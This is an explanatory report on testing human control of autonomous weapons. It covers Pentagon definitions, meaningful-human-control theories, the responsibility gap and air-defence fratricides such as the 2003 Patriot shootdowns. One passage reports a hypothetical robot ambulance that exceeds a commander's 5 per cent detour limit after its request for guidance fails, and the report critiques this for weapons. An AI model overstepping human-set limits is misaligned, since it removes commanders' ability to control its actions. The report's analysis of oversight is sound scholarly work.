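# Human control of autonomous weapons: testing human-machine teams under uncertainty

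## Weapons, operators and the problem of testing them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by that person. Such weapons range from drones that hunt for radar transmitters to systems that defend a base or ship against incoming fire. Armed forces considering them have to decide what a person nearby should still do: approve each attack, watch and stop the bad ones, or only decide when and where to switch the weapon on. They also have to find out whether a person can do that job in combat, with seconds to act and an enemy trying to deceive both operator and machine. This is hard to test because the conditions most likely to make the operator fail are often the ones that could injure someone during the test.

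### Weapons and decision aids

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and quite old weapons can meet it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an arguable case, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. A newer example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that stays over an area until it finds something to strike) that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to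 pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. That description deserves some caution because it comes from one side in a war.

Bareis and Bächle's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes fully autonomous weapons as largely "a conceptual possibility". It uses the term for weapons completely beyond human control, a much stricter definition than the Pentagon's. Somebody still chose to launch the V2U and where to launch it, but the Pentagon's directive counts it as autonomous because the weapon picks its own target after launch.

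With a semi-autonomous weapon system, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets, and the weapon may track the target, time the shot and steer itself in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the "fire and forget" missile as its standard example. Another example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment. Operators largely piloted its earlier versions by hand, but the munition could keep pursuing a target they had selected even after the data link dropped.

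The border between the two categories depends on what counts as a specific group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case this distinction doesn't settle, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected those tanks.

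A decision-support system is software that sorts information for people or recommends what they should do. It cannot fire, so a person or a separate weapon carries out the attack. The Pentagon is building a number of these tools. For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects. The projects' tasks included processing surveillance, identifying battlefield targets and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, but a recommendation that an officer passes on unchecked can determine who is attacked as much as a weapon's own software can.

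### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often describe the operator's position in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding, attacking and looking again. An easy way to tell the positions apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not attack until someone selects or approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon attacks without any operator involvement after activation. "In the loop" roughly matches what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" matches what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems.

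The directive's 2023 glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, whether or not anyone is watching. The Congressional Research Service, like many journalists and officials, instead contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones. From here on, this report uses the glossary's definition.

The same hardware can also change category. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", because the aircraft can carry out a whole mission alone while a person supervises. Yet Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. An inspector could not tell which arrangement a drone uses by taking it apart, because that depends partly on settings and orders.

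The directive's definition of a supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that works a second too late does not meet it. Testers can examine whether a particular operator can stop a particular weapon in time, even though people have long disagreed about how much control humans should have.

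### Testing, evaluation and risk

In the military term "test and evaluation", testing means gathering data on a system under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against criteria. A crew that flies forty drones past a gun and records which ones the gun hits is testing. The officer who then decides that the results are good enough to use the gun at a base beside a civilian airport is evaluating, and that decision can be wrong even if the data are perfect.

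Engineers use developmental testing to find and fix faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions before it is fielded, or put into real use. Who the users are matters a great deal for supervised weapons, because an engineer who helped design the display will find the veto button faster than a conscript at the end of a night shift.

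In September 2025, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, mainly for independent government test teams. Its advice is not binding, and it covers military systems that act physically in the world but not decision aids for people.

In this field, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A gun that wastes ammunition on a bird every week causes frequent but minor harm. If the same gun fires on a helicopter full of wounded soldiers once in ten years, that may well be the larger risk. Holding fire can also cause harm, since a drone that gets through can kill people on the base. Under the Department of Defense directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not comply. The directive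 lists human error and faulty interaction between person and machine among the causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and software faults, so an operator misreading the screen counts as a failure of the weapon system, just as a processor crash does.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a gun faces the same type of drone fifty times, on the same approach and in the same weather. The results will differ a little because the wind shifts, the radar return flickers or the operator glances away. More trials let a tester measure this chance variation, though they do not remove it. After fifty runs, the tester has a much better idea of how often the gun misses on that approach than after five.

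Testers learn about untried conditions from more trials only if the new trials differ from the old ones. If all fifty runs took place in clear daylight, another run in clear daylight adds nothing about fog. Testers have to think of fog and then run a trial in it. With older machinery, engineers could often predict performance in untested conditions because they understood the mechanism. A fuse that works in frost and in desert heat, for example, will probably work on a mild day. Engineers have less to reason from when software has learned its task from examples. The Department of Defense guidebook lists as one of the main difficulties that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily follow, lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

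An enemy adds to the testers' uncertainty because, unlike fog, it can choose when to exploit a weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who discovers that the gun misjudges drones flying low out of the sun will send every drone that way, so a weakness that appeared once in a hundred varied trials can appear in every attack. The Pentagon's directive requires that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers should appoint a team to play the enemy, but that team will try only the tricks that its members think of and the range safety officer permits. A real enemy may find different ones after a month of losing drones.

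A commander who hears that a weapon has passed two hundred trials has learned something about chance variation. How well those trials predict the weapon's performance in the next attack depends on how many different conditions they covered.

### The testing dilemma

Testers can run a mild trial in which the gun fires simulated shots, one drone follows an agreed flight path, and the operator is well rested and knows it is a test. Such a trial puts nobody in danger, but testers learn little about combat from it.

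A much more realistic trial might use live ammunition, jammed radios, several drones approaching from unexpected directions, and friendly aircraft in the same airspace, but a mistake can then result in rounds hitting an aircraft or a house.

The remaining option is to leave the hard condition out of the test, which is the safest choice for the test crew. But somebody will then meet that condition for the first time in use, perhaps a soldier who trusted the test report, or a family living under the line of fire who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety, and the accompanying risk, from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Omitting a test shifts some of the risk back onto people who know less about the weapon than the tester did.

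Waiting until every doubt is gone is also dangerous for a base that drones are already attacking. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials are to give interim or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since people die from late defences as well as faulty ones. But the approvals are only as reliable as the tests, because almost any weapon will appear low-risk if the trials are easy.

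Monitoring after fielding could catch some of what the tests missed. KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers are not evidence about finished weapons. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying than the identified risks, which a careful team should find, because a team that has left a condition untested needs another way to learn what happens in it.

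### A gun with an eight-second veto

A fictional weapon illustrates these problems. An army base lies a few kilometres from a town. A gun on its perimeter is equipped with a radar, a camera and software that looks for hostile drones. When the software classifies an object as a hostile drone, the object appears on an operator's screen as a proposed target. The gun fires unless the operator presses a veto button within the next eight seconds.

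The gun fires unless the operator objects, so the human is on the loop, although the word "proposed" suggests a human in the loop. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. A small software change requiring the operator's approval before the gun fired would make it semi-autonomous. An operator who looked away at the wrong moment would then let a drone through, whereas now the same lapse could let the gun shoot down a friendly helicopter. Neither setting is safe in itself, and nobody yet has the facts needed to decide which one suits the base.

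Before the first live trial the commander has the manufacturer's documents and some results from simulation. Repetition on a firing range would fill some of the remaining gaps, while others call for conditions that no one has tried. The commander does not know:

- How often the software mistakes something else for a hostile drone. Birds, the base's own drones and medical helicopters share the sky, and dust or a low sun may change the answer.
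- How much of the eight seconds the operator really gets. The operator has to notice the proposal, understand it, decide and press, and the gun has to react before the first round leaves the barrel.
- What the operator can check a proposal against. If the screen shows only what the gun's own sensors have picked up, a person may have no good grounds for a veto.
- What happens when four proposals arrive together, each with its own clock.
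- How the operator behaves in the sixth week, after hundreds of correct proposals, compared with the first morning.
- What the gun does if the link to the screen fails. Should the clock simply run on, a supervised weapon has become an unsupervised one.
- Where the rounds that miss come down, and who might be standing there.
- Whether the results of the trial will still hold after the next software update.
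- What the enemy will try once the gun has shot down its first few drones. It could be decoys or jamming, or a cheap swarm whose only purpose is to wear out the operator, or an approach along the route that the base's own helicopters use.

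## What meaningful human control asks for

Testing whether the operator of the base's gun controls it first requires a definition of control. The requirement is usually called meaningful human control, which means that people must understand and influence the use of force enough to direct it and answer for it. Governments and campaigners who agree on little else accept some version of this. They disagree about how much control is enough, who must have it and when, and each answer calls for a different test.

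### A British campaign and an American primer

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data, and such firing could be legal. In March 2013 a junior defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the two statements and found the minister's promise too loose. People set some limits on the mission of even the most independent weapon, so a government could keep the promise and still field a drone that picks its own targets. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out that reading of human control.

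The group set three conditions:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target.
- **Action.** An operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

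All of this applies to individual attacks. An attack may cover several objects, but Article 36 argues that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said control had to mean more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Whether the base's gun meets the action condition depends largely on what counts as one attack. If each drone is a separate attack, the gun fails the condition because it fires when the operator does nothing. If the whole raid is one attack, switching the gun on as the raid begins might count as the positive action. That reading gets weaker the longer the gun stays on, because an officer who activated it on Monday has not considered a helicopter that appears on Thursday. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research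 (UNIDIR) warned in 2014 that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Some could take the shorter phrase to mean control over a whole weapon system, and others control over its critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start instead from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and computers report, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge and judges whether to fire. They contrast the pilot with someone in a room who, without deciding anything, fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light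 bulb comes on.

Horowitz and Scharre's own conditions are that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and that design, testing and training give them effective control. Horowitz and Scharre do not require operators to take a positive action against each target. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that people switch on and supervise without approving every shot, and they regarded these systems as under human control.

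Their condition on design, testing and training has no counterpart in Article 36's list, and it makes testing part of the definition of control. The base's gun fails this condition if nobody has tested it, however alert the operator is. The gun could also fail the condition on informed decisions. An operator who habitually leaves the button alone and lets every proposal run because the screen shows "hostile" decides no more than the person with the light bulb. CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the primer, told diplomats that it was describing how people control existing weapons and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

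### Tracking and tracing

Lists like these don't explain why those particular conditions matter. To explain it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from the idea of "guidance control" in philosophical work on free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from that person's own way of deciding, and if this way of deciding would have responded to a good reason to do something else. A driver who would brake for a child has control of the car even when no child steps out. Applied to machines, the idea gives two conditions, tracking and tracing.

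A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The "system" here includes the people working with the machine, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) makes explicit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the relation as counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what the system would do if the reasons were different. For the gun and a friendly helicopter, that comes to a pair of statements:

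- If the object were a friendly helicopter, the gun and its operator would hold fire.
- If the object were a hostile drone instead, and nothing else spoke against firing, they would fire.

A gun that never fires satisfies the helicopter statement but fails the drone statement. The base could test the gun and operator in two trials that differ in only one relevant fact, such as whether the approaching object transmits a friendly identification signal. If the gun and operator treat both objects the same way, they are not tracking that reason.

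Passing that test would not be enough, because reasons differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses a distinction from the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, which are narrow and immediate ("shoot down this drone"), and distal ones, which lie further back ("keep the people around the base alive"). The gun might hit every hostile drone but drop stray rounds on the town, because nobody gave the software data about where the rounds land. It would still pass a test that only counted drones. The operator could make up for the missing data by vetoing shots towards the town, so whether the system tracks the distal reason may depend on what the operator can do in eight seconds.

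The theory does not specify whose reasons count. The commander wants drones stopped as far out as possible, while the townspeople may want no shooting over their roofs. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians that applies the theory to medical software, points out that deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow. A trial cannot make that decision, so someone has to give the testers a rule beforehand, for example that the gun must not fire east on market days.

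Tracing requires that the machine's behaviour can be traced back to at least one human in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do and is in a proper position to take moral responsibility for it. At the base, an engineer who has never seen the site may know that the software misjudges objects against a low sun. The commander knows that the medical helicopters come in from the west at dusk but has never heard about the problem with the sun, and the operator knows only what the screen shows. Together they know enough to foresee the accident, but on a strict reading none of them meets the condition. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) identifies this as a difficulty for tracing, which has to account for several people and for simpler subsystems that also contribute to the outcome.

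Testers can check one part of tracing, whether the commander understands the weapon, with little effort. Before each of twenty runs, they describe the conditions to the commander and ask whether the gun will fire. A commander who predicts no better than chance does not understand the weapon well enough to take responsibility for it. A high score is evidence of understanding, but it does not show that the commander accepts that responsibility.

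*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) observes that it is unclear whether control, on this account, is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees. If the gun and operator spare 97 helicopters out of 100, a tester can report the figure but cannot use the theory to judge whether 97 is enough. Researchers have begun to measure parts of the concept. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with records of what drivers do while sharing control with an automated car. Collecting both is sensible because an operator can feel in control of a gun that would have fired anyway.

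### How much control, and whose

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single amount of control suits every weapon. They give people three jobs: to act as a fail-safe who catches a malfunction before it kills civilians, to be criminally responsible if the attack turns out to be a crime, and to ensure that a moral agent, rather than an artefact, makes decisions about life and death. The fail-safe is needed even if the machine is better than soldiers on average, because it can make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, researchers have deliberately tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches.

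How closely a person must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels of human involvement, adapted from those of the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person and the software do | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
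| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for example against targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | By agreed exception, for defences that fire only at objects such as incoming shells |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within a plan, with no further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless time and area are so tightly limited that the choice of target is still a person's |

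States would have to agree on the exceptions, so whoever wants less control has to make the case for it. The base's gun is at level 4. It is a defensive weapon meant to fire at uncrewed drones, which counts in favour of an exception. But the exception also requires orderly surroundings, and this gun has a town nearby and friendly helicopters overhead. If its software learned from examples, that would be another reason to demand more control. An operator's veto might therefore be enough for the same gun on a ship in empty sea, while at the base the gun might need an operator's approval to fire, even though a slow operator would then let drones through.

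Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces plan attacks, objects to looking for control only at the moment of firing. Before an aircraft takes off, commanders have set objectives, analysts have identified and studied targets, and planners have chosen weapons and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot may know little of this and still be part of a well-controlled attack.

Control can also fail when a human releases the weapon. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor, describes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps had produced the wrong coordinates and the review process did not catch the error, so control had already failed before anyone released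 the bombs.

If Ekelhof is right, testing the gun's operator covers only part of the control at the base. Other people chose the eight seconds, decide when the gun is on, and are supposed to tell its crew when a helicopter is due. An exercise could include these people and check whether a change in the flight schedule reaches the operator in time.

However, control through planning loses its value as the plan goes out of date. One later version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. If the enemy parks a radar beside a school during that time, even a careful launch decision no longer gives humans much control over the attack.

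### Three means of control and how to test them

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study, sets out three practical means of control. People can limit the weapon, limit the environment in which they use it, or interact with it during use. The scheme comes from a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It is useful to testers because they can turn each means into a claim that a trial could prove false.

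Limits on the weapon restrict what it can do, such as which types of target it may attack. The manufacturer of the base's gun might claim that the gun cannot fire while its barrel points towards the town. A single shot in that direction would disprove the claim, so testers could send simulated drones in from that side, restart the software halfway through an engagement and give the gun a wrong compass heading.

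Limits on the environment restrict where and when people use the weapon. The commander might claim that *no crewed aircraft comes within three kilometres while the gun is switched on*. To test this safely, the base can leave the gun unloaded for a month, switch it on at the planned times and record every aircraft. If one medical helicopter comes that close unannounced while the gun is on, the claim is false.

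Most people picture interaction during use when they hear "human control". A claim about this interaction could be that *a trained operator with four proposals on the screen, one of them a friendly helicopter, vetoes the helicopter before the weapon fires its first round in at least 95 of 100 runs*. Eighty vetoes in 100 runs would be strong evidence against the claim. The claim has to state the number of proposals and the operator's training, because a team that passes with one proposal may fail with four.

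Limits on the weapon and the environment do not depend on anyone's reflexes, and a blocked firing sector may keep working after the operator's screen has gone dark. But they protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Puscas notes that interfaces let people step in when other forms of control falter or when events overturn the assumptions behind a plan. A base with only fixed limits could not adapt to an unexpected hot-air balloon, while an operator working without those limits would have to do a great deal in eight seconds.

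### Judgment and control

The wording of the requirement also affects what armed forces may do. Since 2012 the Pentagon's directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group on these weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

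An officer can finish exercising judgment before launch, but control lasts only as long as a person, or a limit a person has set, still affects what the weapon does. Suppose an officer studies a valley carefully, concludes that its only radars are military, and launches a munition that will search there for six hours with no radio link. The American phrase can permit this, because the officer exercised judgment and the level of judgment may have been appropriate, though the directive's other rules, on matters such as testing and time limits, may still stop the launch. Article 36's version would forbid it if the munition went on to make several attacks that each needed fresh thought.

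A bare demand for "control" has the opposite weakness because, taken literally, it could permit a weapon with an effective abort button and an operator who never considers whether an attack is lawful. The American wording rules out such an operator, and so does the word "meaningful" if used in Article 36's sense.

The UN group's phrase requires both judgement and control. On a plain reading, a carefully considered launch would not be enough if nothing limited the weapon afterwards, nor would a working abort button if nobody was thinking about whether to use it. The officer's munition could pass if tight limits on area, time and targets supplied the control. The word "context-appropriate" also lets the requirement vary with the situation. At sea, it could permit a human veto over the gun, which Article 36's demand for a positive action might not. In a crowded city, it could require more than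 Article 36 does, perhaps a second person's approval. But if the army using the weapon decides alone what the context requires, the UN group's phrase may permit about as much as the American one.

Horowitz and Scharre quote a memorandum in which Article 36 treated "appropriate", "significant" and "necessary" human judgment or involvement as names for the same or similar concepts. That makes sense for campaigners who want the idea to spread, but testers need to know which version they are testing, because the valley munition passes under one and fails under another.

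### Too vague or too restrictive

Critics have called the concept both too vague and too restrictive. Technology and Society's essay calls it ill-defined and "possibly a red herring", since it could mean that a person launches the weapon from thousands of miles away or watches it until impact and can abort. Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" without a clear definition. A decade later, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still describes it as relatively vague and contested in law.

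One reply is that the laws of war already use open-ended standards. They forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and as Article 36 pointed out, nobody can say exactly how much harm is excessive. Commanders must make a moral judgment, and courts and lawyers argue about it afterwards. Vagueness has also helped diplomats, because governments that would have rejected each other's definitions could at least discuss the same phrase.

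Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* tries to make the standard more precise by judging a weapon on time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to test, because a weapon fails if it keeps searching for targets after its permitted time or outside its permitted area. The proposal doesn't set limits in minutes or square kilometres, but once a government sets them for a particular weapon, testers can check whether the weapon stays within them.

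Critics who call the concept too restrictive are objecting to particular definitions of it. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone once it is thrown. Nearly every weapon in history would count as uncontrolled under this definition, so it does not identify what is new about autonomy.

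That criticism seems right about the 2014 wording, but it applies less to Article 36, which asked only for "adequate" information, or to Amoroso and Tamburrini, who allow for existing defences against missiles and shells. Many supporters of the requirement want a ban on autonomous weapons and expect such weapons to fail it, so they won't be troubled that the standard would exclude some weapons. To persuade them, a critic would have to show that it excludes weapons that protect civilians better than the alternatives do, and tests could provide some of the evidence.

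### Command, certification and handlers

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. They argue that continuous control requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows down systems that armies buy for their speed.

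They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one under tree cover, with orders to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it after learning of it partway through.

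Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same behaviour would be more worrying in a weapon, because the machine exceeded a limit that a human had set, and approval came only afterwards. If the base's gun lost its link and determined that the commander's wider purpose justified firing into a forbidden sector, later approval would come too late to stop the shots. An army that adopted the idea for weapons would need to separate the limits a machine may exceed from those it may not, and then cut the link in trials to test whether the machine exceeds only the permitted ones.

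They also define meaningful human control narrowly, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions do not require this relationship for every weapon, and a commander who delegates within tested limits could meet them.

Technology and Society's essay proposes that people certify, before a weapon is used, that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Developers would have to prove that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. The argument rests on how badly people perform under pressure. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had full control of the missiles, and one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Even an attentive person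 needs about half a second to see a problem and react, so the gun's operator loses that much of the eight seconds before starting to think.

This seriously challenges the assumption that adding a human makes a weapon safer. It also makes certification depend heavily on testing, and the essay concedes that engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would misidentify something, so in 2019 its author still wanted humans to identify moving targets. Certifying the gun would also give little assurance about how it would perform with software updated after the trials or against a new enemy trick. Certification and control during use can work together, and passing the tests would be a poor reason to give up the human veto.

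*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) suggests that people working with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect the dog's reasoning but learns through training what it does well and when to hold it back. Wood argues that this makes responsibility clearer, because people expect handlers to know their animals and to answer for using them. He also distinguishes between kinds of trust. A system may very reliably find and hit vehicles without accounting for the civilians beside them, so one that strikes less often because of its safeguards may be the more ethical choice.

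Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. One weakness is that a software update can change the gun's behavior more suddenly than a dog's temperament would normally change. The operator's experience would then be out of date without the operator knowing it. The idea suggests testing particular operators with the version of the gun they will use, and repeating at least some of the tests after each update.

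### The responsibility gap

Behind much of this lies a worry that an autonomous weapon could kill people unlawfully and leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in 2007. He had in mind weapons a good deal more independent than the base's gun, machines that learn and choose for themselves. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
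2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are the people who designed it, the officer who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The designers cannot fairly answer for the death if the weapon made a choice that they neither intended nor could predict, especially if they had warned the buyer that this might happen.
4. The officer cannot fairly answer for it either, because the officer's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
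5. The machine cannot answer for anything, because nothing that people could do to it would amount to punishment.
6. So for some deaths nobody can fairly answer, and using such weapons is unjust.

Testing cannot settle premises 1 and 5. Premise 1 is a moral claim about war. A critic might reject it by pointing to deaths from freak accidents, for which nobody is at fault. Premise 5 depends on what punishment is and whether a machine could undergo it.

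Testing can add people to the list in premise 2. The people who chose the test conditions, signed the report, or approved the gun based on it are also candidates if they knew that nobody had tested the gun at dusk and still approved it for use at dusk.

Testing has its largest effect on premises 3 and 4, which rely on the weapon's behaviour being hard to foresee. Suppose trials show that the gun proposes one friendly helicopter in fifty as a target when the sun is low. A commander who has read this and leaves the gun on at sunset, with helicopters due, cannot claim to be surprised if it proposes one. Neither can designers who saw the same result and shipped the software unchanged. But if nobody tested the gun in low sun, both have a better excuse, so limited testing can widen the responsibility gap as well as leave the weapon dangerous.

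Sparrow could rightly answer that knowing the odds is different from controlling the outcome. But people blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver did not choose which child to hit. Similarly, the commander would be responsible for taking the risk. More data will not settle the philosophical question of whether the commander would also be responsible for the particular death, as someone who aimed at the helicopter would be.

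Criminal responsibility can also be hard to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who accepted a one-in-fifty risk may have had neither in the legal sense. The state could still compensate the families, which would repair some of the damage but would not condemn anyone for a crime.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case that looks a lot like one, in which the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people had made decisions before those shots. A chain of decisions shows who was involved, but finding fault also requires that someone in the chain knew enough and could have acted differently, which is close to what tracing requires.

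The opposite danger is that a person who had no real control gets the blame. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* notes that people can remain "in the loop", or legally liable, when they can no longer steer a system effectively. The gun's operator could easily end up in this position, with a veto button, eight seconds to use it and no other source to check the screen against. If trials show that well-trained, rested operators miss most of the gun's wrong proposals, it is hard to blame the one on duty when the helicopter came in. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever saw those results and kept the eight-second limit.

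## How operators lose control of automated weapons

Official inquiries into accidental shootings provide some of the best public evidence of crews failing to stop a weapon they had the authority to stop. Three of the best-documented cases involve air defences: American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024. Investigators only look at engagements that went wrong, so their findings can show how a crew failed but not how often crews succeed. Automation played a different part in each case, and a smaller one than people sometimes claim.

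### Patriot in 2003

The US Army used the ground-based Patriot system in the invasion of Iraq, mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

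The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query from the battery that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

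The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery could not query the aircraft in a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it had never loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of who else was flying.

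The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or how to recognise false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

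The inquiry supports a narrower conclusion than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it, because this crew had almost no other evidence. Their one check was the missing IFF reply, which seemed to confirm the computer's classification but was not independent of it, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the target.

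Much less is public about the second shooting. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Two batteries mistook his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers broke standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary of the inquiry leaves out why the batteries misidentified the jet and which procedures the soldiers broke.

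### What the Patriot tests had and had not covered

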